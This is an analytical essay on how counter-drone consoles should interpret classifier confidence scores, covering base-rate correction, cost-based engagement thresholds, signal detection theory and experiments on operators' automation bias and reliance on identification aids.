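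Confidence scores are even less reliable for kinds of objects absent from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high scores to inputs far enough from the training examples. At that distance the network's logits change linearly, so the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing, and softmax converts that gap into a score near 1. An object can therefore score 0.99 as a quadcopter whether it closely resembles the quadcopters in the training data or nothing there.

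Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated a radar that recognizes drones by the echo from their rotors. They trained classifiers on two drone models, a fixed-wing drone and birds, then added a racing drone and a six-rotor drone as unfamiliar objects. The best classifier labelled 91% of the familiar objects correctly. They used a separate novelty detector to flag the unfamiliar ones, and measured how often it scored a random unfamiliar object as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the four versions they compared scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

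The paper gives more weight to another result: its method sorted the two new drones into separate groups almost perfectly. That could help an analyst build a library of new models. But an operator first needs to know that a track is unfamiliar, and the simulated system did little better than chance at detecting this.

Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, had more success with real radio recordings of 24 drone types. They trained their software on 18 types and held back six. It measures how far a signal lies from the center of each familiar class and rejects the signal as unknown if it falls outside the normal spread of the nearest class. They report that this separated the unknown drones effectively. All 24 types came from one dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a new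 drone at a new site. The approach suggests that it would be useful for the console to give a separate warning when an object is unfamiliar, because the class score can't be relied on to do so.

Unexpected objects can also appear at familiar sites. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that protect birds of prey near wind turbines. The classifier was 98.2% accurate on test images, but paragliders from a nearby airfield considerably raised the rate of false bird detections.

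### The effect of the base rate

Even when the score is calibrated and the objects are familiar, it can be far off, because calibration holds only for a particular mix of objects. Test sets often contain many drones, and researchers sometimes assume an even mix. For example, *AVID* (2026), a set of bird and drone images, includes an estimate of how separable the two classes are, which assumes they are equally common. But over most airfields on most days, birds and aircraft greatly outnumber drones.

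The correction comes from Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Take an illustrative score of 0.95 from a classifier calibrated where half of all tracks are drones. The odds that the object is a drone are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Because the odds were even before anyone saw the score, all of that comes from the evidence: a score like this is 19 times as likely for a drone as for something else. At another site, the operator should multiply the local odds by the same 19:

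odds after the score = odds before the score × 19

If 1% of tracks at the new site are drones, the odds before the score are 1 to 99. The score raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%.

Counting tracks gives the same answer. If 100 of 10,000 tracks are drones, and 19% of drones and 1% of other objects get a score of about 0.95, the console will show that score for 19 drones and for 99 birds, aircraft and other objects. Only 19 of the 118 tracks with that score are drones. If one drone in ten is hostile, and hostile drones look the same to the sensor as harmless ones, about two of the 118 tracks, or 1.6%, are hostile.

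| Share of tracks that are drones (illustrative) | Chance that a track scored 0.95 is a drone | Chance that it is a hostile drone, if one drone in ten is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 68% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how often drones are present. Shulman's best sound detector found 93.8% of drones with a false alarm rate of 1%. In the test recordings, where about one clip in eight contained a drone, roughly 93% of its alarms would be correct. That share would fall to 49% if one clip in 100 contained a drone, and to about 9% if one in 1,000 did. The clips last one second, so a microphone that judged each second separately would raise about 36 false alarms an hour when no drones were present.

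The correction makes an even bigger difference for the camera system that Suttorp and colleagues tested. More than 99% of its "drone" decisions on the test set were right, but it reported a drone in about 31% of the frames that had none. If its error rates stayed the same and 1% of frames had a drone, only about 3% of its "drone" decisions would be right. The real figure could well be higher, because the test frames without a drone were mostly brief gaps in footage of a drone, and a sky that has been empty all day may be easier to judge.

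This correction for a change in the mix of classes, which statisticians call "label shift", works only if the objects within each class still look the same to the sensor. If the birds at the new site are herons and the training data had gulls, the 19 may be wrong. The original scores also have to be calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that most neural networks' scores are not.

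A change in the base rate can also make errors in the original score more serious. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that such an error stays the same size in log odds, but its size as a probability can change a lot. Suppose the illustrative 0.95 should have been 0.90. Where half the tracks are drones, the error is five percentage points. Where 1% are drones, the correct probability is about 8%, not 16%, so the operator would think a drone about twice as likely as it is.

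Correcting for the base rate moves all the scores up or down together without changing their order. As *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains, it doesn't change how well the classifier tells the classes apart. To tell them apart better, the operator needs more evidence. If a second sensor with independent errors also gave evidence of 19 to 1, the odds would rise to 361 to 99, or 78%. Software can combine successive looks at one track in a similar way, as the bird cameras do. However, ten frames of the same gull against the same bright cloud aren't independent evidence, and software that treated them as independent would soon show a score near 100%.

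Someone also has to supply the base rate. A site's own logs are a reasonable start, but the share of drones may vary with the hour, the season and the direction of approach, and an attacker chooses when to come. During a raid, a 1% base rate from the day before would be far too low. The console should also show whether its score already includes a local base rate. An operator who doesn't know might skip the correction, or apply it twice and turn a correct 16% into about 0.2%.

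### When engaging is worth the risk

The decision to engage depends on the probability p that the track is hostile. Let C_wrong be the loss from engaging a track that is not hostile and C_miss the loss from letting a hostile one through. For simplicity, suppose that correct decisions incur no loss and that engagements always succeed.

If the operator engages, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong, because a loss occurs only if the track is not hostile. If the operator holds fire, it is p × C_miss. Engaging is better when the first cost is smaller than the second. Rearranged, that gives the rule:

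engage when p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

In decision theory, it is a standard result that the probability threshold for engaging a target depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a wrong engagement. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the explanation for classifiers to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a wrong engagement, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. That might suit a jammer protecting a crowded barracks, where a mistake would disrupt a surveyor's drone flight. If a wrong engagement is 20 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, which might suit a missile battery near an air route, where a mistake could kill everyone aboard an airliner. Both ratios are illustrative.

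The formula also works in reverse, showing what a chosen threshold implies about the relative harm of the two errors. A commander who wants operators to be 90% sure before firing is implicitly treating a wrong engagement as nine times as bad as a miss. Many people will be uneasy about putting lives on a single scale, and the formula doesn't settle what the ratio should be or whether the law permits firing.

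Some consoles could use a fixed setting that marks a track for engagement when its drone score passes some value. Under the same illustrative assumptions, one drone in ten is hostile and a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong engagement. A track should then be marked only if the chance that it is hostile is above about 5%, which requires at least a 48% chance that it is a drone. A score of 0.48 is enough where half of all tracks are drones, but the score has to reach 0.99 where only 1% are.

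With the harms of the two errors reversed, no drone score is high enough to justify engagement. Even if the object were certain to be a drone, the chance that it was hostile would be 10%, far below the 95% threshold. The operator would need separate evidence about whose drone it was or what it was doing. One fixed setting therefore can't suit both the jammer and the missile battery, or even the same jammer at two sites.

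The threshold also depends on how reliable the weapon is. If an engagement stops a hostile drone only half the time, it prevents half as much harm on average, and the illustrative 5% threshold rises to about 9%. The harm from a wrong decision also differs from track to track, so a drone heading for a fuel depot should have a lower threshold than one leaving the area.

Operators can often wait and look again. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes methods that force a decision on every case, and notes that fixed cost thresholds become unreliable when the probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a wrong engagement carries a loss of 1, a miss carries a loss of 20, and a camera check always gives the right answer but carries a loss of 0.5 for the time it takes. The operator should then hold fire when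 the probability of a threat is below 2.5%, engage when it is above 50%, and check the camera in between. As the drone gets closer, less time remains, so the loss from a check grows and checking is worthwhile over a narrower range of probabilities.

This is also why the threshold for displaying a track should usually be much lower than the threshold for engaging it. Showing a gull takes a little of the operator's attention, but the operator can't check an attacker that the console hides.

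### An operator's sensitivity and willingness to say "hostile"

Two operators can disagree about a track because one is better at telling hostile tracks from harmless ones, or because one is more willing to call a track hostile. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists have used since the 1940s, separates these two causes.

Signal detection theory treats the evidence about each track as a single quantity that is higher, on average, for hostile tracks than for harmless ones. The two groups overlap, so some harmless tracks look more threatening than some hostile ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the point above which the operator says "hostile". An operator who lowers the criterion catches more hostile tracks but also raises more false alarms, and d′ stays the same.

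Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for working out d′ from behavior:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Three illustrative operators show how it works.

| Operator | Hostile tracks called "hostile" | Other tracks called "hostile" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
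| Ana | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Ben | 98% | 50% | 2 |
| Cleo | 84% | 50% | 1 |

Ben catches more attackers than Ana but is no better at telling hostile tracks from harmless ones. He just says "hostile" more readily, and new instructions might be all he needs. Cleo catches as many attackers as Ana but raises three times as many false alarms, so she needs better training or a better picture. In a trial that recorded only hits, Ben would rank first and Ana and Cleo would tie.

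The best criterion depends on the base rate and the costs, as the engagement threshold does. An operator should say "hostile" when the evidence is more likely to come from a hostile track than from another one by at least this factor:

(share of other tracks / share of hostile tracks) × (C_wrong / C_miss)

If one track in 1,000 is hostile and a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong engagement, the best rule is to engage only when the evidence is at least about 50 times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a harmless one. An operator with a d′ of 2 following this rule exactly would engage only about 17% of hostile tracks. With these illustrative numbers, that is the best that one look at the evidence allows, though it could be mistaken for poor performance or deep distrust of the equipment. Researchers who see operators ignore many correct alerts therefore need to know the base rate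 before they call it algorithm aversion.

Operators seldom follow the rule exactly. Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments in which, when base rates or costs changed, people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the criterion.

### Why a human check adds less than it seems

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person could add to an alarm, such as a classifier's label, if the two had independent information and the person combined it perfectly. A person and an alarm that each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches 2.06, only 0.06 more than the alarm alone. If the person gives the alarm too little weight, the pair can do worse than the alarm alone.

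Some of the benefit is lost because the alarm gives only a yes or no. If the machine gave its full range of evidence, the second pair could reach 2.24. This is a good reason to show operators a score as well as a label, provided the score is reliable and they know how to use it.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied similar mathematics to a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the decision to engage or abort to a person. They measured the person's contribution as the share of uncertainty about that decision that remains once the machine's label is known. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, the contribution fell below 20%, even though the person could overrule every label. The result was the same whether the person had to approve each engagement or could only stop it, but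 the model ignores time pressure, which could matter a great deal.

The model assumes a rational person who knows how good the machine is. Such a person should usually defer to a much better machine, so a small contribution from them isn't a sign of carelessness. But it means that a rule requiring a person's approval may change few decisions, while the person still takes the blame when something goes wrong.

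The model also assumes that the person's information is independent of the machine's. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine mislabels 10% of tracks as hostile or harmless, and that an operator who examines them also errs 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, so 1% of tracks have a wrong label that nobody catches. Now suppose that the operator accepts 80% of the labels without examining them. The share of wrong labels that get through is:

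10% × (80% + 20% × 10%) = 8.2%

| Outcome, as a share of all tracks (illustrative) | Operator examines every label | Operator accepts 80% unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Right label stands | 81% | 88.2% |
| Wrong label corrected | 9% | 1.8% |
| Right label overruled | 9% | 1.8% |
| Wrong label uncaught | 1% | 8.2% |

An operator who is right 90% of the time will also overrule some correct labels, as the third row shows. If the operator always has the last word, the final decision is wrong on 10% of tracks in both columns, which is no better than the machine alone. The careful operator's advantage is in disagreeing with the machine on 18% of tracks, which include nine-tenths of the machine's errors. These disagreements are valuable mainly when they lead to a third look, because simply letting the operator's view prevail adds very little.

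If the operator and the classifier must both label a track hostile before anyone fires, wrong engagements fall from 10% of harmless tracks to 1%, but missed attackers rise from 10% to 19%. These figures assume the same error rates as before and an operator who examines every track. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on the base rate of attackers and the harm each kind of error does.

Assuming that the operator's errors are independent of the classifier's is optimistic, even if the operator examines every track. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on checking software, cites experiments in which separate teams of programmers made overlapping mistakes, and a model that attributes the overlap to some problems being hard for everyone. It argues that whether a person's errors are independent of a machine's has to be measured, and that a badly organized review can destroy the independence.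 A small, distant drone against a bright sky is hard for both the classifier and the person looking at the camera. If the operator in the example were wrong on half of the tracks that the classifier got wrong, examining every label would leave errors uncaught on 5% of tracks, instead of the 1% expected under independence.

Seeing the classifier's label first may make the overlap worse, because the operator may look for rotors and find them. Supervisors could ask operators to judge the camera image before the console shows the label, or to check the label against a sensor that the classifier didn't use. Either would take time that the operator may not have.

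By the same arithmetic, that time would probably do more good if it went to examining more labels than to examining them more accurately. If the operator still accepts 80% of labels unexamined, cutting their own error rate from 10% to 1% reduces uncaught errors from 8.2% to 8.0%. Examining 60% of labels instead of 20%, with no improvement in skill, reduces them to 4.6%.

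## Experiments on accepting and rejecting identification advice

The operator who accepts 80% of labels unexamined is hypothetical, and a realistic rate can't be calculated from arithmetic alone. Researchers can try to estimate one by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it. Few of these experiments involve counter-drone operators. Most participants have been cadets, soldiers, image analysts, students or members of survey panels.

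### The West Point aircraft task

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They started with five practice pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback, then saw ten test pictures with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five test pictures were easier than the last five, in which a distinguishing feature could be completely hidden.

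After giving a first answer, the cadet received advice from a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the teammate as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. The experimenters randomly varied the source of the advice, the description of the teammate and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, the cadet was told that the team could not be reached, and the first answer stood.

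Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from an earlier survey, which used the same task in nine countries in 2022. The group was the 702 respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5% of rounds compared with 11.6%. They changed more often when the advice was described as well tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to them. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate for both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary statistics give much higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, though cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures.

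The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants might not have been able to check the advice against the picture in the harder ones. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. The paper's measure of algorithm aversion was nearly the same in the two groups, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated in their use of AI and less prone to automation bias, but just as reluctant to accept correct advice.

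### What the percentages are percentages of

When cadets received wrong advice, they followed it at about twice the reported rate of 3.9%, because the denominator for that rate includes rounds in which the advice was right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper's denominator is 516, which is close to that total.

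Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on the 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the AI advice was wrong. After adjustment for AI background, attitudes toward AI, practice accuracy, age and sex, cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates are higher than the earlier rates mainly because the denominator now includes only rounds with wrong advice. If half of the easier rounds had wrong advice, which random assignment makes likely, the unadjusted counts give almost the same result.

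| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice rounds, if these were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Same share after the paper's adjustments | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of right-advice rounds, if these were half | 89% | 90% |

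The last row shows a flaw in the measure of aversion. Someone who guessed at random would agree with right advice half the time before seeing it, so nobody could reject right advice in 89% of rounds. The measure must count it as rejection when people had already given the right answer, saw that the advice agreed, and kept their answer.

Practice scores give a rough idea of how many cases this involves. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds. If they were equally accurate in the test, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds in which they received correct advice. In at least 170 of the 229 cases of "aversion", the cadet would then have been right from the start. The public was right in only 52% of practice rounds, so more of its 718 cases could be real rejections of the advice.

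The near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% could therefore hide a large difference. On the same rough assumptions, cadets accepted a correction they needed in about 29 of 59 rounds, and the public in about 78 of 382. These estimates depend heavily on the practice scores and on an even split of right and wrong advice, so they are too uncertain to show that cadets were better at accepting corrections. But because such a difference is possible, the paper's figures can't establish that the two groups were equally averse.

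The paper also reports that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This comparison has the same fault, because a participant had to change an answer to count as biased but only had to keep one to count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm. But the problem is larger, because many of these participants did not disagree with the algorithm to begin with.

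### Are the cadets better calibrated?

The finding about wrong advice is much better supported. Cadets followed it less than half as often as the public did, and the 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted rates don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). It is less clear whether this amounts to better calibration.

Calibrated reliance means following advice about as much as its accuracy warrants. In this experiment, four of the eight kinds of advice were right and four were wrong, so on average the advice was no better than chance. A participant who ignored all of it would have made no errors of commission and lost nothing overall. The cadets rarely switched, which was the better policy here, but a group that distrusted all advice would also have rarely switched. To distinguish calibrated reliance from general distrust, experimenters would have to vary the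 accuracy of the advice and see whether cadets followed the more accurate advice more.

The cadets' reaction to the descriptions is some evidence of discernment, since it is sensible to give more weight to a thoroughly tested system. But the advice described as well tested was no more accurate than the rest, so noticing the description could not improve a cadet's results. The paper calls the two descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but each was a single sentence about the source's history, unlike the confidence score on a console, which is a number attached to a particular track. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), students managing simulated uninhabited vehicles did see how confident the software was in each recommendation. Low confidence made them accept less advice, both right and wrong.

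Skill may also explain the gap. People who can read the picture need advice less, and the cadets were much better at reading it. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. A person whose true accuracy is 77% will get three or fewer right about a third of the time, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

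The samples also differ in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to many more people. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but less clearly true of the decision to believe an algorithm. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they earned a small amount of course credit for finishing.

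Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage. Their regression gives this little support, because neither background in AI nor attitude toward it predicted whether a person followed wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have made a difference, but it could be military training, selective admission, effort on the survey or skill with aircraft.

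The study did not test omission errors. Participants made no second decision when they received no advice, so the experiment can't show whether cadets would overlook an aircraft that the software had failed to flag. Such errors may be the greater danger for a counter-drone operator whose screen shows no alerts.

Participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and the experimenters then reminded them of it. A console usually shows its label first, so the operator may never form an independent opinion. People probably follow wrong labels more often in that situation than participants did in these experiments. The aircraft task also let participants tell from an aircraft's shape which side it belonged to, which an operator often can't do when both armies fly the same quadcopter.

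### The same task in nine countries

The public data come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preregistered experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the US. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right.

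Horowitz and Kahn studied how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people changed their answers after AI advice. The estimate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle range, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. In their view, novices are averse to AI, people who know a little over-rely on it, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

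The rise and fall in switching is statistically significant, but switching counts any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The most knowledgeable group switched even less than the novices (16% versus 20%), so it is unclear why a low rate should indicate aversion among novices but appropriate use among experts.

The accuracy results support the theory better. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at people who had scored below 60% during practice. When these people changed an answer on AI advice, the change improved it about half the time among those with little AI background and nearly 70% of the time among those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped weaker performers decide when to accept its advice.

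Few respondents had much background in AI, though. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, so the high end of the curve depends on a small number of people. The paper's basic model of switching after AI advice also accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation, so a commander couldn't use a quiz about AI to identify the operators who would follow a wrong label. The later West Point analysis found no effect of AI background, but it tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

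Skill at the task had a clearer effect. Respondents who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The cadets scored about one and a quarter pictures higher out of five than the public. If switching falls steadily with skill, that difference should lower the cadets' switching rate by only about two percentage points. This weakens the argument that skill alone explains the cadets' results, although a noisy five-picture test would understate the effect of skill.

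People with above-average trust in AI switched noticeably more when they read that the algorithm had been extensively tested, while people with below-average trust paid little attention to how well tested it was. An operator who distrusts AI may also be unmoved by a good test record or a high confidence score on the screen. Harder rounds, with less time or more of the aircraft hidden, raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points.

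### Aids for detecting and identifying soldiers

In a series of experiments on a simpler problem, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked university students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the terrain around Fort Sill, Oklahoma, with help from an aid that indicated whether a soldier was present. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002) covers three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on themselves. They rated automated aids more highly than human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be perfect, and so hold a machine's mistakes against it more than they would a person's.

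Their follow-up, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), examined how people respond after seeing the aid fail. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the increase was unwarranted, so explaining errors doesn't necessarily produce well-judged reliance. Telling an operator that the radar confuses gulls with quadcopters at long range may keep a few false alarms from destroying the operator's trust in it, but it may also make a poor radar seem better than it is.

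A Canadian defense project studied a problem closer to identification on a counter-drone console. Its aid sends a query to a soldier's transponder and reports "friend" if it receives the correct reply. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working. Small drones that carry no IFF equipment pose the same difficulty. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 participants identify simulated soldiers with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was.

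The researchers measured reliance by how far participants shifted their criterion for calling a target hostile. People should be readier to shoot when "unknown" nearly always means an enemy, and more cautious when it often means a friend. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. A counter-drone unit could similarly tell operators how often drones that gave no friendly response at that site have turned out to be hostile.

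*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes three of the project's experiments on reliability. People's trust in the aids guided how they used them, even though that trust was not necessarily well calibrated. In the third experiment, the way a display presented reliability also affected how well people relied on the aid.

In 2026, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) reported that aviators' ratings of their own trust were not enough to predict how they used automation in a simulated set of simultaneous tasks. This is compatible with the Canadian result, because trust can influence reliance on average and still be a poor guide to what a particular person will do when busy. A unit that surveys its operators about trust should also check its logs to see how often they overrule the console.

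Even an aid that only helps people find targets may affect how they identify them. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched for simulated people in a virtual environment by day and by night, with and without software that highlighted targets. Depending on the condition, the software was more likely to highlight enemies, more likely to highlight friends, or equally likely to highlight either. The highlighting improved detection. If a counter-drone system were more likely to highlight hostile drones, an operator could learn that highlighted objects are usually hostile and start to treat the highlight as an identification. This might happen with a radar tuned to detect the enemy's most common drone.

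A reliable aid can influence experts too. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images using software that marked likely targets. As the software became more reliable, the analysts found more of the real targets but also reported more false ones. In signal detection terms, they seem to have become more willing to say "target". One plausible reason is that they checked marks less carefully when the marks were usually right. Twelve analysts are too small a sample to show how common this is, but they did the job for a living, which is rare among participants in this field.

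### What operators do after false alarms and misses

Two aids can be wrong equally often and still deserve different treatment. Suppose 100 tracks cross a site, ten of them are drones, and each aid is wrong about four tracks. The first sounds an alarm only for six of the drones. The second sounds an alarm for all ten drones and for four birds.

| Illustrative aid | When an alarm sounds | When no alarm sounds |
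|---|---|---|
| Prone to misses | 6 tracks, all drones | 94 tracks, 4 of them drones |
| Prone to false alarms | 14 tracks, 10 of them drones | 86 tracks, none of them drones |

An operator using the first of these aids should act on every alarm but keep watching the sky when the aid is silent. With the second, the operator should check each alarm but can relax between alarms. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and depending on the aid's silence "reliance", which is narrower than the usual meaning of "reliance".

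In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions and was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Participants complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses, and depended on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms.

Earlier work had left open the possibility that people might react differently to false alarms and misses simply because false alarms are usually easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues made the two equally noticeable. Trust then fell by a similar amount for both, but behavior still differed. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown the main effect of the type of error.

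On a real site, an operator learns that an alarm was false as soon as the camera shows a gull, but may never hear about a drone the system missed. False alarms are also common where drones are rare, even with a good detector. Operators may therefore learn to doubt alarms long before they learn to doubt the system when it reports nothing, which encourages both mistaken rejections and errors of omission. Supervisors could partly correct this by flying test drones and telling operators afterward which ones the system missed.

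Trust also depends on when errors occur. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* describes a simulated agricultural vehicle that participants steered by hand while an imperfect system warned of collisions. Participants trusted the system less and thought it less reliable when its errors were more recent. Two counter-drone operators with equally accurate equipment could therefore finish a shift with different opinions of it if one saw three false alarms in the first hour and the other saw three in the last.

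Lower compliance is a mistake when the operator dismisses alarms without checking them, or extends doubt about one system to another with a better record.

### Training and accountability

People tend to stop checking automation that rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), participants did a simplified set of flight tasks while software monitored the gauges for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed the same, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low.

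Trainers can expose operators to failures before they go on duty, without making the counter-drone system itself less reliable. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this approach in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with 24 participants who ran a simulated process-control system. An aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could.

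Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of the relevant information before accepting its advice. The researchers recorded which data each participant opened, so they could detect poor checking even when the aid was right. The training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Participants could still accept a diagnosis without looking at everything needed to verify it, and some followed a false one. The same measure would suit a counter-drone simulator, which could record whether an operator opened the camera view before confirming a label.

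This result is somewhat at odds with the camouflage experiments, in which students who had watched an aid fail came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Seeing failures in training might lead one operator to check labels more carefully and another to reject them all. An exercise made up mostly of failures would teach operators to reject a system that is usually right. Trainers could instead show failures at a realistic rate, among many correct labels, and then test whether operators still accept the correct ones.

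Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), compared two-person teams with people working alone and taught some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The likely reason is that people can apply what they were taught when advice appears, but nothing prompts them to remember it when an alert is missing. Regular camera sweeps of the sky, whether or not the console shows anything, may be a better defense against omissions.

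Two-person teams were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow directions that other information contradicted. Adding a second operator at the same screen may therefore help little, since both see the same label. It might help more if one of them worked from the camera without seeing the classifier's output, but the experiment did not test this.

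In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their performance in a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. What people have to answer for probably matters, because an operator whose supervisor reviews only response times has good reason to accept labels quickly.

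Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier tried the same treatment on professionals, testing 25 airline pilots in a simulator in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not reduce their errors. Pilots who already felt more responsible for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer mistakes, but this is a correlation, so the sense of responsibility may not have caused the checking. Professional pilots may take accountability for granted, in which case a reminder from an experimenter would add nothing. Military operators know that an inquiry will follow any friendly-fire death, so they may well be more like the pilots than the students.

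## Experiments on ways of displaying confidence

Changing the display may be cheaper than retraining operators, because one software update can reach every console. But researchers disagree about whether showing confidence helps. A score could help operators discount weak labels, but it could also slow them down, go unused, or make a wrong label more persuasive. The effect depends partly on which probability the score expresses.

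### Which probability to show

"The system catches 90% of threats" and "90% of its threat labels are right" are different statements. The sound detector that Shulman tested found about 94% of drones, but most of its alarms would be false where drones are rare. A cautious system's threat labels can also be mostly right while it misses most threats. For example, if 100 of 10,000 tracks at a site are hostile and the system labels just 20 tracks hostile, 18 of them correctly, its hostile labels are right 90% of the time, but it misses 82 hostile tracks. An operator looking at a hostile label needs to know how often such labels are right. The share of threats caught is more useful to a commander deciding how many lookouts to post.

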